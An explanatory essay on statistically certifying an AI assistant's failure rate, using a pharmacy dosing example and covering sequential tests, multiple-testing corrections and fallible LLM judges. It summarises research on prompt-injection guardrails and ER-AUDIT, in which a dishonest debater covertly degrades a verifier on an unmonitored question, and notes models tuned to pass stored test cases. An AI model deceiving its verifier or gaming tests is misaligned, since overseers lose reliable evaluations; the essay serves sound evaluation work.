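*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proved this for any number of requirements. As with the twenty dose questions, a bad product misses at least one requirement, and to be accepted it must pass that requirement's test, which it does at most 5% of the time. The tests need not be independent, so the result applies here, where both tests use the same answers. Berger's example was upholstery fabric, with nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability.

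However, making each individual test easier to pass would break the 5% guarantee. Berger showed that the worst case is a product that just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others, which has close to a 5% chance of passing overall.

In the pharmacy's case, the 10% limit covers both faults, because an answer that gives too high a maximum also fails to give the label's maximum. When faults can occur separately, the total share of faulty answers can approach the sum of their limits. Suppose the pharmacy also required that fewer than 5% of answers omit a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol. An assistant could then meet every requirement while almost 15% of its answers had some fault. Pál and Makai make the same point about reactor models with several outputs. When a claim is about all the outputs together, they recommend counting a run as a success only if every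 output stays within its limits.

The every-request claim for twenty dose questions also needs no correction. Its problem was false rejection, which larger plans solve. For an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time on every request:

| Plan for each request | Answers for 20 requests | Chance that all 20 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 299 answers, no failures | 5,980 | 0.25% |
| 473 answers, up to 1 | 9,460 | 18% |
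| 628 answers, up to 2 | 12,560 | 59% |
| 773 answers, up to 3 | 15,460 | 85% |
| 913 answers, up to 4 | 18,260 | 95% |

Tripling the number of answers turns an almost certain rejection into an almost certain pass, with the same protection for customers.

### When the tester picks out the ones that pass

Suppose the pharmacy tests 100 requests and publishes a list of those that pass, instead of requiring all of them to pass. If the assistant failed exactly 1% of the time on every request, about five would pass the 299-answer test by luck, and all of them would be listed by mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake would be above 99%.

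A simple remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. For 100 requests, the permitted chance is 0.05/100 = 0.05% each, and the zero-failure formula gives ln(0.0005)/ln(0.99) = 756.3, or 757 answers per request. The chance of at least one wrong entry is at most the sum of the chances for each entry, which is 100 × 0.05% = 5%. Because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, 1,000 requests would need only 986 answers each. The correction makes good requests harder to certify. A request with a failure rate of 0.1% passes the 757-answer test only 47% of the time, so the pharmacy may again prefer to allow a few failures.

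The same problem arises when developers try several versions of the assistant's instructions and keep one that passes. If twenty versions each fail 1% of the time and are tested on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes the 299-answer test is 64%. Developers can apply the correction, which takes 597 answers per version, or they can use practice answers to choose one version and test only that one on 299 fresh wordings. The second option takes fewer answers but leaves them without a passing version if the chosen one fails.

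### An average over a fixed set of requests

A tester might also want a claim about the average over a fixed set of requests, giving each the same number of answers. The failure rates then differ from one answer to the next in a planned way, so the count is no longer binomial. The zero-failure bound still holds. If the n answers have failure rates p₁, …, pₙ with average p̄, then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ,

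because the geometric mean of a set of numbers is never larger than their ordinary mean. With two requests that fail 0% and 2% of the time, for example, the chance of two passes is 0.98, slightly below 0.99² = 0.9801. Uneven failure rates therefore make a lucky pass less likely, and 100 requests with three answers each and no failures support the claim that the average rate is below 1%.

*Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) extended this to tests with failures. At the usual confidence levels, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound remains valid for the average, except in the irrelevant case where all answers but one fail. The paper also corrected several others that had assumed the lower bound was also valid. That lower bound is slightly too high when exactly one answer fails, though at a nominal 95% the true confidence never drops below 94.87%. *Simple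 Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a corrected formula that works at every confidence level.

This average counts each request equally. To weight the average by use, the pharmacy can draw a request at random for each answer, in proportion to how often customers make it. Either average can be acceptable even if the assistant often fails customers who make one particular request. With three answers per request, if the assistant gets a request wrong half the time, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three answers will be right.

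### Certifying models with these bounds

Chaudhary and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method in Lumos, their language for describing prompt distributions, to test two small models that interpret images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each test, a program drew a random driving scene and a simulator turned it into a picture. The model answered one question about it, such as whether a right turn was possible. They used 200 pictures per test and computed two-sided 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

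| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The right turn was always possible, but in rain Qwen2-VL almost always said it was not. On the question about stopping, both models did better in rain than in clear weather. A third test, on recognising an obstacle, brought the number of confidence intervals to twelve. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so anyone who picks out the most striking one should apply a correction. Dividing the 5% by twelve would make little difference here, raising the upper end of Qwen2-VL's interval for the right-turn question in rain from 10% to about 12%.

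To keep the draws independent, Lumos starts every draw from the same initial state with fresh random numbers, and requires any model used as a judge to begin a new session for each draw. It also forbids tools that store earlier responses. The pharmacy needs the same precaution, because a server that saved its answers could return an old one when the same wording was drawn again.

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires each draw to be a pass or a failure. In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues used a tool that calculates limits on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt will keep an email address private. This produced numbers between 0 and 1 for each of 50 prompts, so they used the empirical Bernstein bound instead, which takes into account the observed spread of the numbers. For Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, the lower and upper limits averaged 52% and 76%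 over ten tests. Judging one sampled answer per prompt as private or not gave 94–99%. The results differ because the tool's limits account for everything the model could generate, while the sampled answers reflect only its default settings.

Jawad and colleagues combined the bound with a search for good instructions for guardrails. Their guardrails were language models instructed to block attacks on another AI system, such as commands hidden in a document. The researchers aimed to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target of 10%, 20% or 30%, with 90% confidence.

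The simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 candidate instructions from training data. It runs each one on separate certification data, computes the Clopper-Pearson bound with the permitted error divided by 20, and discards every candidate whose bound exceeds the target. It selects the remaining candidate that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs. On two collections of attacks, with two models and three targets, CPS found an acceptable candidate in eight of twelve cases and returned nothing in the other four.

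Small samples account for part of that. One collection had only 149 attacks for certification. At a 10% target, a candidate could miss at most five of them (3.4%), while a single candidate tested without the correction could have missed nine.

The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites the instructions repeatedly in response to earlier results, so the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of candidates does not cover it. CRISP therefore limits how much information from the certification data reaches the search. It first computes a bound from the training data and rejects the candidate if that bound is too high. Otherwise, it checks whether the certification data give a bound lower than the training one. If they do, it reveals only that the check succeeded. If they don't, it releases a coarsely rounded figure and counts this release toward a limit. The search ends when the limit is reached.

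CRISP certified instructions in all twelve cases. With gpt-5.4-mini on the larger collection, the certified instructions let through 78%, 85% and 89% of harmless inputs as the target for missed attacks rose from 10% to 30%. Every candidate that either procedure certified missed a share of attacks at or below the target on fresh test data.

One such result per case is weak evidence for a 90% guarantee, so Jawad and colleagues also repeated CRISP on 50 random divisions of the larger collection. It certified instructions 49 times at the 20% target and all 50 times at the 30% target, and the test results met the target every time. The average shares of missed attacks were 9% and 15%, respectively, about half what the targets allowed. The procedure therefore appears cautious and probably rejects some instructions that are good enough.

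These targets are much looser than the pharmacy's. Choosing among 20 candidates at a 1% threshold with the same 90% confidence would require testing 528 attacks with none missed. The guarantee also assumes that new attacks resemble the certification data and that each gets one attempt. When Jawad and colleagues allowed 40 altered versions of each attack, the instructions written by one standard optimiser let at least one version through for 80% of attacks.

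## Stopping early, extending a test and testing again

In the plans so far, the pharmacy fixes the number of answers, collects them all and decides once. Testers often want to stop when the result looks clear, collect more answers after a near miss, or test again after a repair. Most of these changes raise the chance of false acceptance above 5% if they are not planned.

### What an unplanned change costs

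As noted earlier, moving from the 299-answer plan to the 473-answer plan after one failure gives the assistant a second chance to pass. If none of the 174 extra answers may fail, an assistant that fails 1% of the time passes with probability

P(no failure in 299) + P(one failure in 299) × P(no failure in 174)  
= 0.0495 + 0.1496 × 0.1740 = 0.0756, or about 7.6%.

If the pharmacy would also have moved on to the 628-answer plan after a second failure, the chance is 9.3%, and it grows with each further extension. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who rechecks an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to get a false positive eventually.

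Starting over with a new test is worse. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing each new 299-answer test, so its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A tester can safely take a second sample if it is planned in advance. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes Dodge and Romig's double sampling, in which inspectors took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. The pharmacy could collect 350 answers and pass the assistant if none fails. If exactly one fails, it would collect 164 more and pass the assistant if none of those fails. The total chance of false acceptance is just under 5%. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time would pass 91% of the time, about as often as under the 473-answer plan, but the test would need only about 390 answers on average.

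### Watching a zero-failure test

A tester can check a zero-failure test after every answer without affecting the result, because the first failure settles it. If the test ends there, rejecting a bad assistant takes few answers, on average 95 if it fails 1% of the time and 10 if it fails 10% of the time.

The tester can also stop early, with a weaker claim, if every answer so far has passed. After t passes in a row, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/t), or 2.0% after 150 answers. The 95% confidence holds even if the tester checks the bound after every answer and stops at any point. If an assistant's true failure rate is 1%, for example, the bound is wrong only once it drops below 1%. That takes 299 passes in a row, which has a probability of just under 5% however often the tester checks. When a plan allows failures, each extra check adds new ways for the bound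 to be wrong.

Testers can also monitor fixed plans that allow failures, using a method that *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) describes for any fixed-size test. After each answer, the tester calculates the probability that an assistant exactly at the threshold would still pass, given the results so far. This probability starts at 5% or just below. In the 299-answer test, it reaches 37% after 200 passes and drops to zero after a failure.

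Koning and van Meer also show that the tester may stop following the plan at any point and use the current probability as the permitted chance of false acceptance in a new test on fresh answers. Suppose the pharmacy planned 473 answers with up to one failure, and one of the first 300 has failed. An assistant at the threshold would get through the remaining 173 answers without another failure with probability 0.99¹⁷³, or 17.6%. The pharmacy can therefore switch to any continuation that such an assistant would pass at most 17.6% of the time, such as 316 more answers with up to one further failure. After a failure in the 299-answer test, the probability is zero, so the test cannot be extended this way.

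### A bet that the assistant is good

Sequential tests are designed from the start to let the number of answers depend on the results. They work like a betting game in which a bookmaker believes that the assistant fails 1% of the time and offers fair odds on every answer. The pharmacy starts with £1. If it stakes everything on a pass, each pass multiplies its money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses it all. On average, the pharmacy's money stays the same if the bookmaker is right and shrinks if the assistant fails more often than the bookmaker believes.

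A player who starts with £1 in such a game and stops on reaching £20 cannot end with more than £1 on average. So the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty, however long the player continues. This is *Ville's inequality*. If the pharmacy reaches £20, it can reject the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more, with at most a 5% chance of false acceptance. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this principle "testing by betting". Statisticians call the running total an *e-process* if it starts at 1 and its average is at most 1 at any stopping point when the null hypothesis is true.

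Staking everything on each answer reproduces the zero-failure test, because 299 passes in a row turn £1 into just over £20. A more cautious player could stake only part of the money, so that each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The game is still fair at a failure rate of 1%, since 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. The pharmacy now needs 332 answers to reach £20 without a failure, 587 with one failure and 842 with two.

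These multipliers compare how probable each outcome is at a failure rate of 0.1% and at 1%. A test built on that ratio is a *sequential probability ratio test*, which comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It also has a lower limit at which the tester gives up. With both risks at 5%, that limit is 0.05/0.95, or about £0.05. Here is how this test compares with the fixed plan of 628 answers and up to two failures, if the fixed plan stops at the third failure:

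| True failure rate | Fixed plan: chance of passing | Fixed plan: average answers | Sequential test: chance of passing | Sequential test: average answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 628 | 100% | 332 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 620 | 98% | 420 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 480 | 37% | 490 |
| 1% | 5% | 290 | 5% | 250 |

For a good assistant, the sequential test saves about a third of the answers, and little further saving is possible. A lower limit in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) implies that any test with both risks at 5% needs at least 393 answers on average for an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that among tests with the same two risks, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average at either of the two rates it compares. Between those rates, it can need more on average than a fixed plan, as the row for 0.5% shows.

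An unlucky run can also take far more answers than the average, well past 842. If the pharmacy could collect only 628 answers, the sequential test would pass an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% only 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the fixed plan. Koning and van Meer give a similar example with 100 normally distributed measurements. The fixed test detected the effect 91% of the time and the sequential probability ratio test 79%, while a version that had to estimate the size of the effect during the test detected it 47% of the time. A tester with a firm limit on the number of answers may therefore do best with a fixed plan and a rule for stopping once the assistant can no longer pass.

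### Choosing the bet

The pharmacy picked its multipliers by guessing that a good assistant fails 0.1% of the time. If the guess is wrong, the test takes longer but is no less safe. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) used such bets to certify teams of AI agents. Certification took an average of 14.6 to 403.9 tasks, depending on the size of the bet, and the measured rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.71%.

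A tester who cannot guess can split the pound among several bets and add up the winnings. If half of the pound is on the best bet, that bet needs to multiply its stake by 40 at most, instead of 20. With the pharmacy's multipliers, this takes at most 77 more passes.

The choice of formula can matter far more. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) bounds the failure rate of repeated answers to one prompt, and sorts prompts into certified safe, shown to be unsafe and undecided. The bound is meant to hold at every sample size at once, but it comes from a general inequality that doesn't get tighter when failures are rare. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 32,000 answers without a failure.

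All these bets require that, if the assistant is bad, each new answer has at least a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before. Newly drawn wordings meet this condition, but repeated answers to one wording do not. With the all-or-nothing assistant, a tester who draws one wording and asks it 299 times has a 99% chance of reaching £20. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point with a coin that is tossed once and whose result is counted repeatedly. The bettor wins half the time, when the limit should be 5%.

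### ER-AUDIT: a sequential test over paraphrases

*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the stake-everything bet to paraphrases. Its procedure, ER-AUDIT, checks verifiers, models that judge answers. Developers can improve a verifier by training it on transcripts of two other models debating a question. The researchers wanted to know whether a dishonest debater could argue for the right answer to that question while making the verifier worse at a related question that nobody monitors.

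One of their examples is a story in which a parcel arrives on a Tuesday. The monitored question is about something else, and the dishonest debater answers it correctly but also mentions Wednesday. After training on the transcript, the verifier is asked a paraphrase of the hidden question and answers that the parcel came on Wednesday.

ER-AUDIT compares the verifier before and after training. For each wording of the hidden question, it divides the drop in the probability of the right answer by the gain on the monitored question, or by a small minimum if the gain is below it. If this score exceeds a threshold, the wording is a *counterexample*. To set the threshold, the researchers deliberately damaged some verifiers, recorded the worst score on each question and took the 25th percentile of those scores.

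The verifiers choose between two options with a single token, so the auditor can read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling answers. Each wording therefore has a fixed verdict. The test bounds the share of wordings that degrade, like the earlier share claim for a tester who can see each wording's failure rate directly. It does not measure how often sampled answers are wrong, and a wording can count as degraded even if the verifier still favours the right answer.

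Each question's audit has two stages. First, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra writes 100 varied paraphrases in batches, and the auditor looks for a counterexample among them. One counterexample is enough, so these paraphrases need not be independent. If the auditor finds none, the second stage draws fresh paraphrases in separate calls, up to 100 each from gpt-5.6-terra and Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8. The search paraphrases cannot count towards the test, because a question reaches the second stage only if all of them passed.

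After t test paraphrases without a counterexample, the lower bound on the share of non-degraded wordings is

L = η^(1/t),

where η is the permitted chance of error. This is the zero-failure bound stated in terms of successes. In the betting game, t successes turn £1 into £(1/τ)ᵗ against a bookmaker who claims that the share is at most τ, and L is the largest τ for which that sum reaches 1/η. The first theorem establishes that the bound holds at all values of t at once, for the reason given above. With η = 5% and a budget of 100 paraphrases, no question can get a bound above 97%.

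A single counterexample sets the bound to zero, even after 99 good paraphrases, because the bettor loses everything. A tester who fixed the sample size at 100 in advance and found one counterexample could still claim, with 95% confidence, that more than 95% of wordings were sound. ER-AUDIT gives up that possibility so that the tester can stop at any time. Its bet suits a search for any sign of damage, but a tester who can tolerate a few failures should use a more cautious one.

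The second theorem applies to several paraphrase generators at once. The auditor computes a bound for each at confidence 1 − η and reports the lowest, which holds for every generator at the same confidence, without dividing η among them. The lowest bound can be too high only if the bound for the worst generator is too high, which happens with probability at most η. Berger's result for products with several requirements uses the same argument. The lowest bound also covers any mixture of the generators, and a third theorem extends it, with a penalty, to distributions close to such a mixture.

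### What ER-AUDIT found

Wang and colleagues tested three verifiers with 8 to 20 billion parameters on 222 pairs of questions about stories and 101 pairs about science. They trained one copy of each verifier on honest debates and another on debates with a dishonest participant. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the search found these numbers of hidden questions with a counterexample:

| Question set | After honest debates | After dishonest debates |
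|---|---|---|
| Stories (222) | 90 (41%) | 103 (46%) |
| Science (101) | 35 (35%) | 40 (40%) |

The other two verifiers also had more counterexamples after dishonest debates, and the average lower bound was lower for all three on both sets. On the stories, however, all three had higher ordinary accuracy on the hidden questions after dishonest debates than after honest ones. On the science questions, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 62% before training to 50% after dishonest debates, which would have revealed a problem without any audit.

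The difference between honest and dishonest training is modest. A gap of 13 between two independent samples of 222 would not be unusual, so the main evidence for a difference is that the same pattern appeared with every verifier and both question sets. The honest copies also trained on more story debates (222, compared with 184 for the dishonest copies), because the researchers kept only the dishonest debates that met their criteria.

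The 41% is a share of questions, and the share of wordings that degrade may be much smaller. If only 1% of a question's wordings degrade, 100 independent draws include at least one of them 63% of the time. Likewise, if one in a hundred paraphrases changed the meaning of the question, the search would include at least one invalid paraphrase for most questions, and it could be mistaken for a counterexample. This is another reason to have people check the paraphrases before running the models on them.

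### Letting earlier failures guide the search

Random sampling finds faults slowly. If two early failures both involve misspelled questions, a developer will want to try more misspelled ones. Adding them makes the sample unrepresentative of the paraphrase distribution, so it can't support a claim about the average failure rate. In their work on adaptive auditing, Zhou and colleagues study what other claims such a sample can support.

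The audit involves two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that the system meets a minimum score on every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the total, such as 5%. Rejecting it shows that the system falls below the minimum on at least one such group. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search method will find a group below the minimum within m tests. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

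The auditor tests the model's null by betting on failures, and may choose a new group before every bet. If no large group is weak, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so Ville's inequality still applies. Suppose the pharmacy suspects that misspelled questions fail 10% of the time and bets against a failure rate of 1%. Each failure then multiplies its money by 10, and each pass multiplies it by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Two failures in the first 18 answers are enough to reach £20. Evidence that an assistant is bad can therefore accumulate much faster than evidence that it is good.

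Declaring a pass takes longer than declaring a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that before m tests, no valid method can declare a pass with a probability higher than its permitted error rate, because an auditor who will later find a weak spot and one who won't can get identical results until then. After m tests, a second bet starts, on successes, and the audit ends when either bet reaches £20.

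One experiment used 448 science questions and a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness exposed it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a sampling scheme fixed in advance often missed it and passed the system. That verdict was correct about those audits but could easily be mistaken for a sign that the system was sound. An audit shows that no large group of questions is weak only if the auditor would eventually find any such group, and the proof that it would holds only in the limit of an unlimited budget.

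They also audited a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of items overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to sample mostly from those with low agreement.

The pharmacy's developers can run such a search on practice wordings and fix what they find before the acceptance test draws new wordings at random.

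### After a repair or an update

If the pharmacy wants more evidence about an assistant that has not changed, it should continue the old bet with the money it has left rather than start again with a new pound. An assistant that has been repaired, or whose supplier has updated the model, is a different system and needs its own test. Khosravi and Huo point out that a guarantee calibrated before an update does not carry over to the updated model. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite an AI agent for testing hypotheses whose estimated error rate rose from 8.2% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

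The new test needs fresh wordings. Suppose three of 299 wordings failed and the developers added those three questions, with correct answers, to the assistant's instructions. The assistant might then pass on all 299 even though its failure rate on other wordings had barely changed. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new version behaves perfectly on every stored test case and wrongly on everything else.

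Fresh wordings do not solve the problem of repeated attempts, and the Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of versions in advance. Sun and colleagues instead spread a single error budget over an unlimited number of versions. With a total budget δ, version r gets

δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²).

These amounts add up to δ however many versions follow, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With a total budget of 5% and a threshold of 1%, the zero-failure tests are:

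| Version | Permitted chance of false acceptance | Answers needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 806 |

The chance that the pharmacy ever accepts a bad version is then at most 5%. A version that fails 0.1% of the time passes the tenth test only 45% of the time, so for later versions the pharmacy will probably want larger plans that allow some failures.

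Sun and colleagues tried this approach on two AI analysts, one that judged whether two drug products were equivalent and one that judged whether to launch a new product feature. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update to the analyst, which had to pass a test on newly simulated data. The analysts were supposed to make false claims at most 5% of the time. Without the test, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With it, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power available from the best choice of valid updates.

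The tester can reuse the same wordings if the developers learn only whether each version passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) represents the developers' options as a tree, in which each verdict leads to one next version. Until a version passes, the tree has only one branch, a run of failures, so no new version depends on the particular wordings and the budget above is enough. After a pass, the tree branches and the tester has to allow for every path.

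In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe REUSE, a method that divides the budget among all possible histories of decisions. They had a language model propose changes to a classification program for 200 rounds, using the same evaluation set throughout. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with none of those accepted by REUSE.

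The pharmacy's developers can hardly repair an assistant without seeing its wrong answers. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) calls for a new test set for every evaluation once developers have seen any results. Checking the 486 wordings for a second version costs $243 at $0.50 each, a reasonable price for showing the developers what went wrong.

The pharmacy should also test each version against the original 1% threshold, not against the previous version. If it accepted any update that was at most 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates could add one percentage point to the failure rate. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this gradual decline under the name "bio-creep".

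The pharmacy needs to record the version, date, wordings and result of every test it starts. A test abandoned after an early failure still uses up its share of the budget. If the record leaves that test out, the pharmacy will test the third version on 486 answers when it should use 567.

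## When a fallible judge decides what counts as a failure

The calculations so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Two pharmacists who read 299 answers may make almost none. A test with thousands of answers usually needs a language model as judge, which will flag some good answers and pass some bad ones.

Two rates describe these mistakes. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, so a judge with a TPR of 80% misses one failure in five. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags, so a judge with an FPR of 2% flags one good answer in fifty.

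### The flagged rate

If the assistant's average failure rate is p, the judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the remaining answers. The probability that it flags a newly drawn answer is therefore

r = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

An assistant whose failure rate is exactly the threshold θ has a flagged rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ, and the tester has to show that the tested assistant's true flagged rate is lower than this. If the assistant answers each wording once, the number of flags is binomial, so the earlier formulas apply to flags.

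Suppose the judge has a TPR of 80% and never flags a correct answer. After 299 answers without a flag, the upper confidence bound on the flagged rate is 0.997%. The bound on the failure rate is 0.997% / 0.8, or about 1.25%, which is too high to support the pharmacy's claim of a rate below 1%. To support it, the pharmacy must show a flagged rate below 0.8%, which takes 373 answers without a flag, only 74 more than before. The tester must know the judge's TPR to make this correction.

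False alarms increase the number of answers needed far more than missed failures do. Suppose the judge also has an FPR of 2%, and the tester knows both error rates exactly. The judge then flags 2% of answers from a perfect assistant and 2.78% from one that fails 1% of the time. In a test of 1,200 answers, that averages about 24 flags for the perfect assistant and 33 for the other. The test needs roughly 1,200 answers to give the perfect assistant even a 50% chance of passing while keeping the chance of false acceptance at 5%. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time would need about 5,200 answers for a 95% chance of passing, compared with 628 under a perfect judge.

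At a threshold of 0.1%, the judge flags 2% of a good assistant's answers and 2.078% of a bad one's, and an even chance of passing takes roughly 90,000 answers. That is about 75 times as many as at a 1% threshold, compared with ten times as many for a perfect judge. The increase is larger with a fallible judge because the gap between the two rates shrinks tenfold while the noise from false alarms stays the same.

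A small mistake about the FPR would also ruin the test. If the FPR were really 1.2%, the judge would flag 1.99% of responses from an assistant that fails 1% of the time, which is about the rate the tester expects from a perfect assistant.

### Rechecking the flagged answers

The pharmacy can remove false alarms by having a pharmacist read every flagged answer and counting only the failures the pharmacist confirms. If the pharmacist makes no mistakes, the combined procedure has an FPR of zero. If the judge's FPR is 2%, the pharmacist will have to read about six good answers in a test of 299. Without the recheck, the pharmacy could count every flag as a failure. This is safe for customers, but a perfect assistant would get through 299 answers without a flag only 0.24% of the time.

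The recheck doesn't catch missed failures, because nobody reads the answers the judge passed. But with the recheck, a false alarm takes up only the pharmacist's reading time, so the pharmacy should instruct its judge to flag anything doubtful. A judge with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 10% would now be a good choice, although it would send about 30 of 299 answers to the pharmacist.

A pharmacist who knows that the model will fail the test if one failure is confirmed may be tempted to excuse a flagged answer. Mixing the flagged answers with unflagged ones, without labels, reduces that temptation.

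### A test that corrects for the judge

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues give a test for when people cannot recheck every flag and nobody knows the judge's rates. People label a small *calibration set* of answers, and the judge labels the same answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the TPR and FPR. The judge alone then labels a much larger set, and the system passes if the share of flags falls below a critical value:

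c = r_θ − 1.645 × √[ r_θ(1 − r_θ)/n + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ].

Here r_θ is the estimated flagged rate at the threshold, n is the number of answers in the large set, which only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the calibration set. The first term under the root accounts for sampling error in the large set, and the other two account for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. A small calibration set therefore lowers the critical value and makes the test harder to pass.

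The researchers prove that the chance of false acceptance is at most 5% plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They also derive when the test has a better chance of passing a good system than the human labels alone. For large samples and a true failure rate p, the condition is

(TPR − FPR)² > [ θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

With a threshold of 25% and a true failure rate of 15%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% meets this condition, but one with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% does not. The condition is much harder to meet in the pharmacy's case, where the threshold is 1% and the assistant fails 0.1% of the time. Even a judge that never missed a failure would need an FPR below about 0.1%.

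Most of the experiments used thresholds far above 1%. In simulations with a 25% threshold, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, false acceptance stayed near or below 5%, and the corrected test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good. With the TPR fixed at 95%, its advantage was gone by an FPR of 50%. The researchers found similar patterns with two small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and with the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The judges were Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

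The simulations also included an ideal version of the test that uses the judge's true rates. It always did better than the practical version, and more judge labels cannot eliminate the difference because they don't reduce the error in the estimated rates. With the pharmacy's judge, which has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, a perfect assistant would need about 850 human-labelled good answers for a 50% chance of passing, even with unlimited judge labels. If people labelled 299 answers themselves, without the judge, the same assistant would be certain to pass.

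Small calibration sets can give very different estimates of the same judge's FPR. To illustrate cases where the two tests disagree, Feng and colleagues print four samples of 25 tweets, all with the same classifier and judge. The estimated FPRs were 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. These samples are not typical, but the first shows how a bad estimate can lead to a false certification. The flagged rate of 45% was low compared with the estimated FPR of 53%, so the test certified that the classifier was wrong less than 30% of the time. The true error rate was 41%.

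In the second sample, the judge flagged all three failures and none of the good answers. The formula therefore sets both calibration terms to zero, as if the judge were known to be perfect. But catching three out of three failures is compatible with a TPR as low as 37%. The researchers acknowledge that their normal approximation may be unreliable when failures are rare, and suggest using exact Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

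Limits on the plausible rates, such as a TPR of at least 50%, made their test more powerful, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. If the limits are wrong, the test may accept too many bad systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead derives such limits from the calibration data. Its estimates of the failure rate had up to about 9% less squared error than those of comparable methods. The method allows some bias in exchange, so it suits a tester who wants a good estimate better than one who must limit false acceptance.

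### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same two sets of labels but does not estimate the TPR or FPR. It takes the flagged rate in the large set and corrects it by the judge's average error in the small one:

estimate = flagged rate in the large set + (human failure rate − flagged rate in the small set).

Suppose the judge flags 2.8% of 10,000 answers. In a further 500, it flags 3.0% and people find 1.2% to be failures. The estimate is 2.8% + 1.2% − 3.0% = 1.0%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human failure rate and multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

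estimate = human failure rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the small set).

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance in large samples than correcting with the estimated TPR and FPR. For pass-or-fail labels, no such method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* are consistent with these results, since the PPI tests usually passed more good systems than the corrected test, especially with poor judges.

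How much this helps the pharmacy depends on how often the judge raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues give variance formulas that can be applied to a failure rate of 1%, a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 2% and a very large judge-labelled set. In that case, plain PPI has about twice the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, while PPI++ has 22% less variance than that estimate. If the judge raised no false alarms, either version would have about 80% less.

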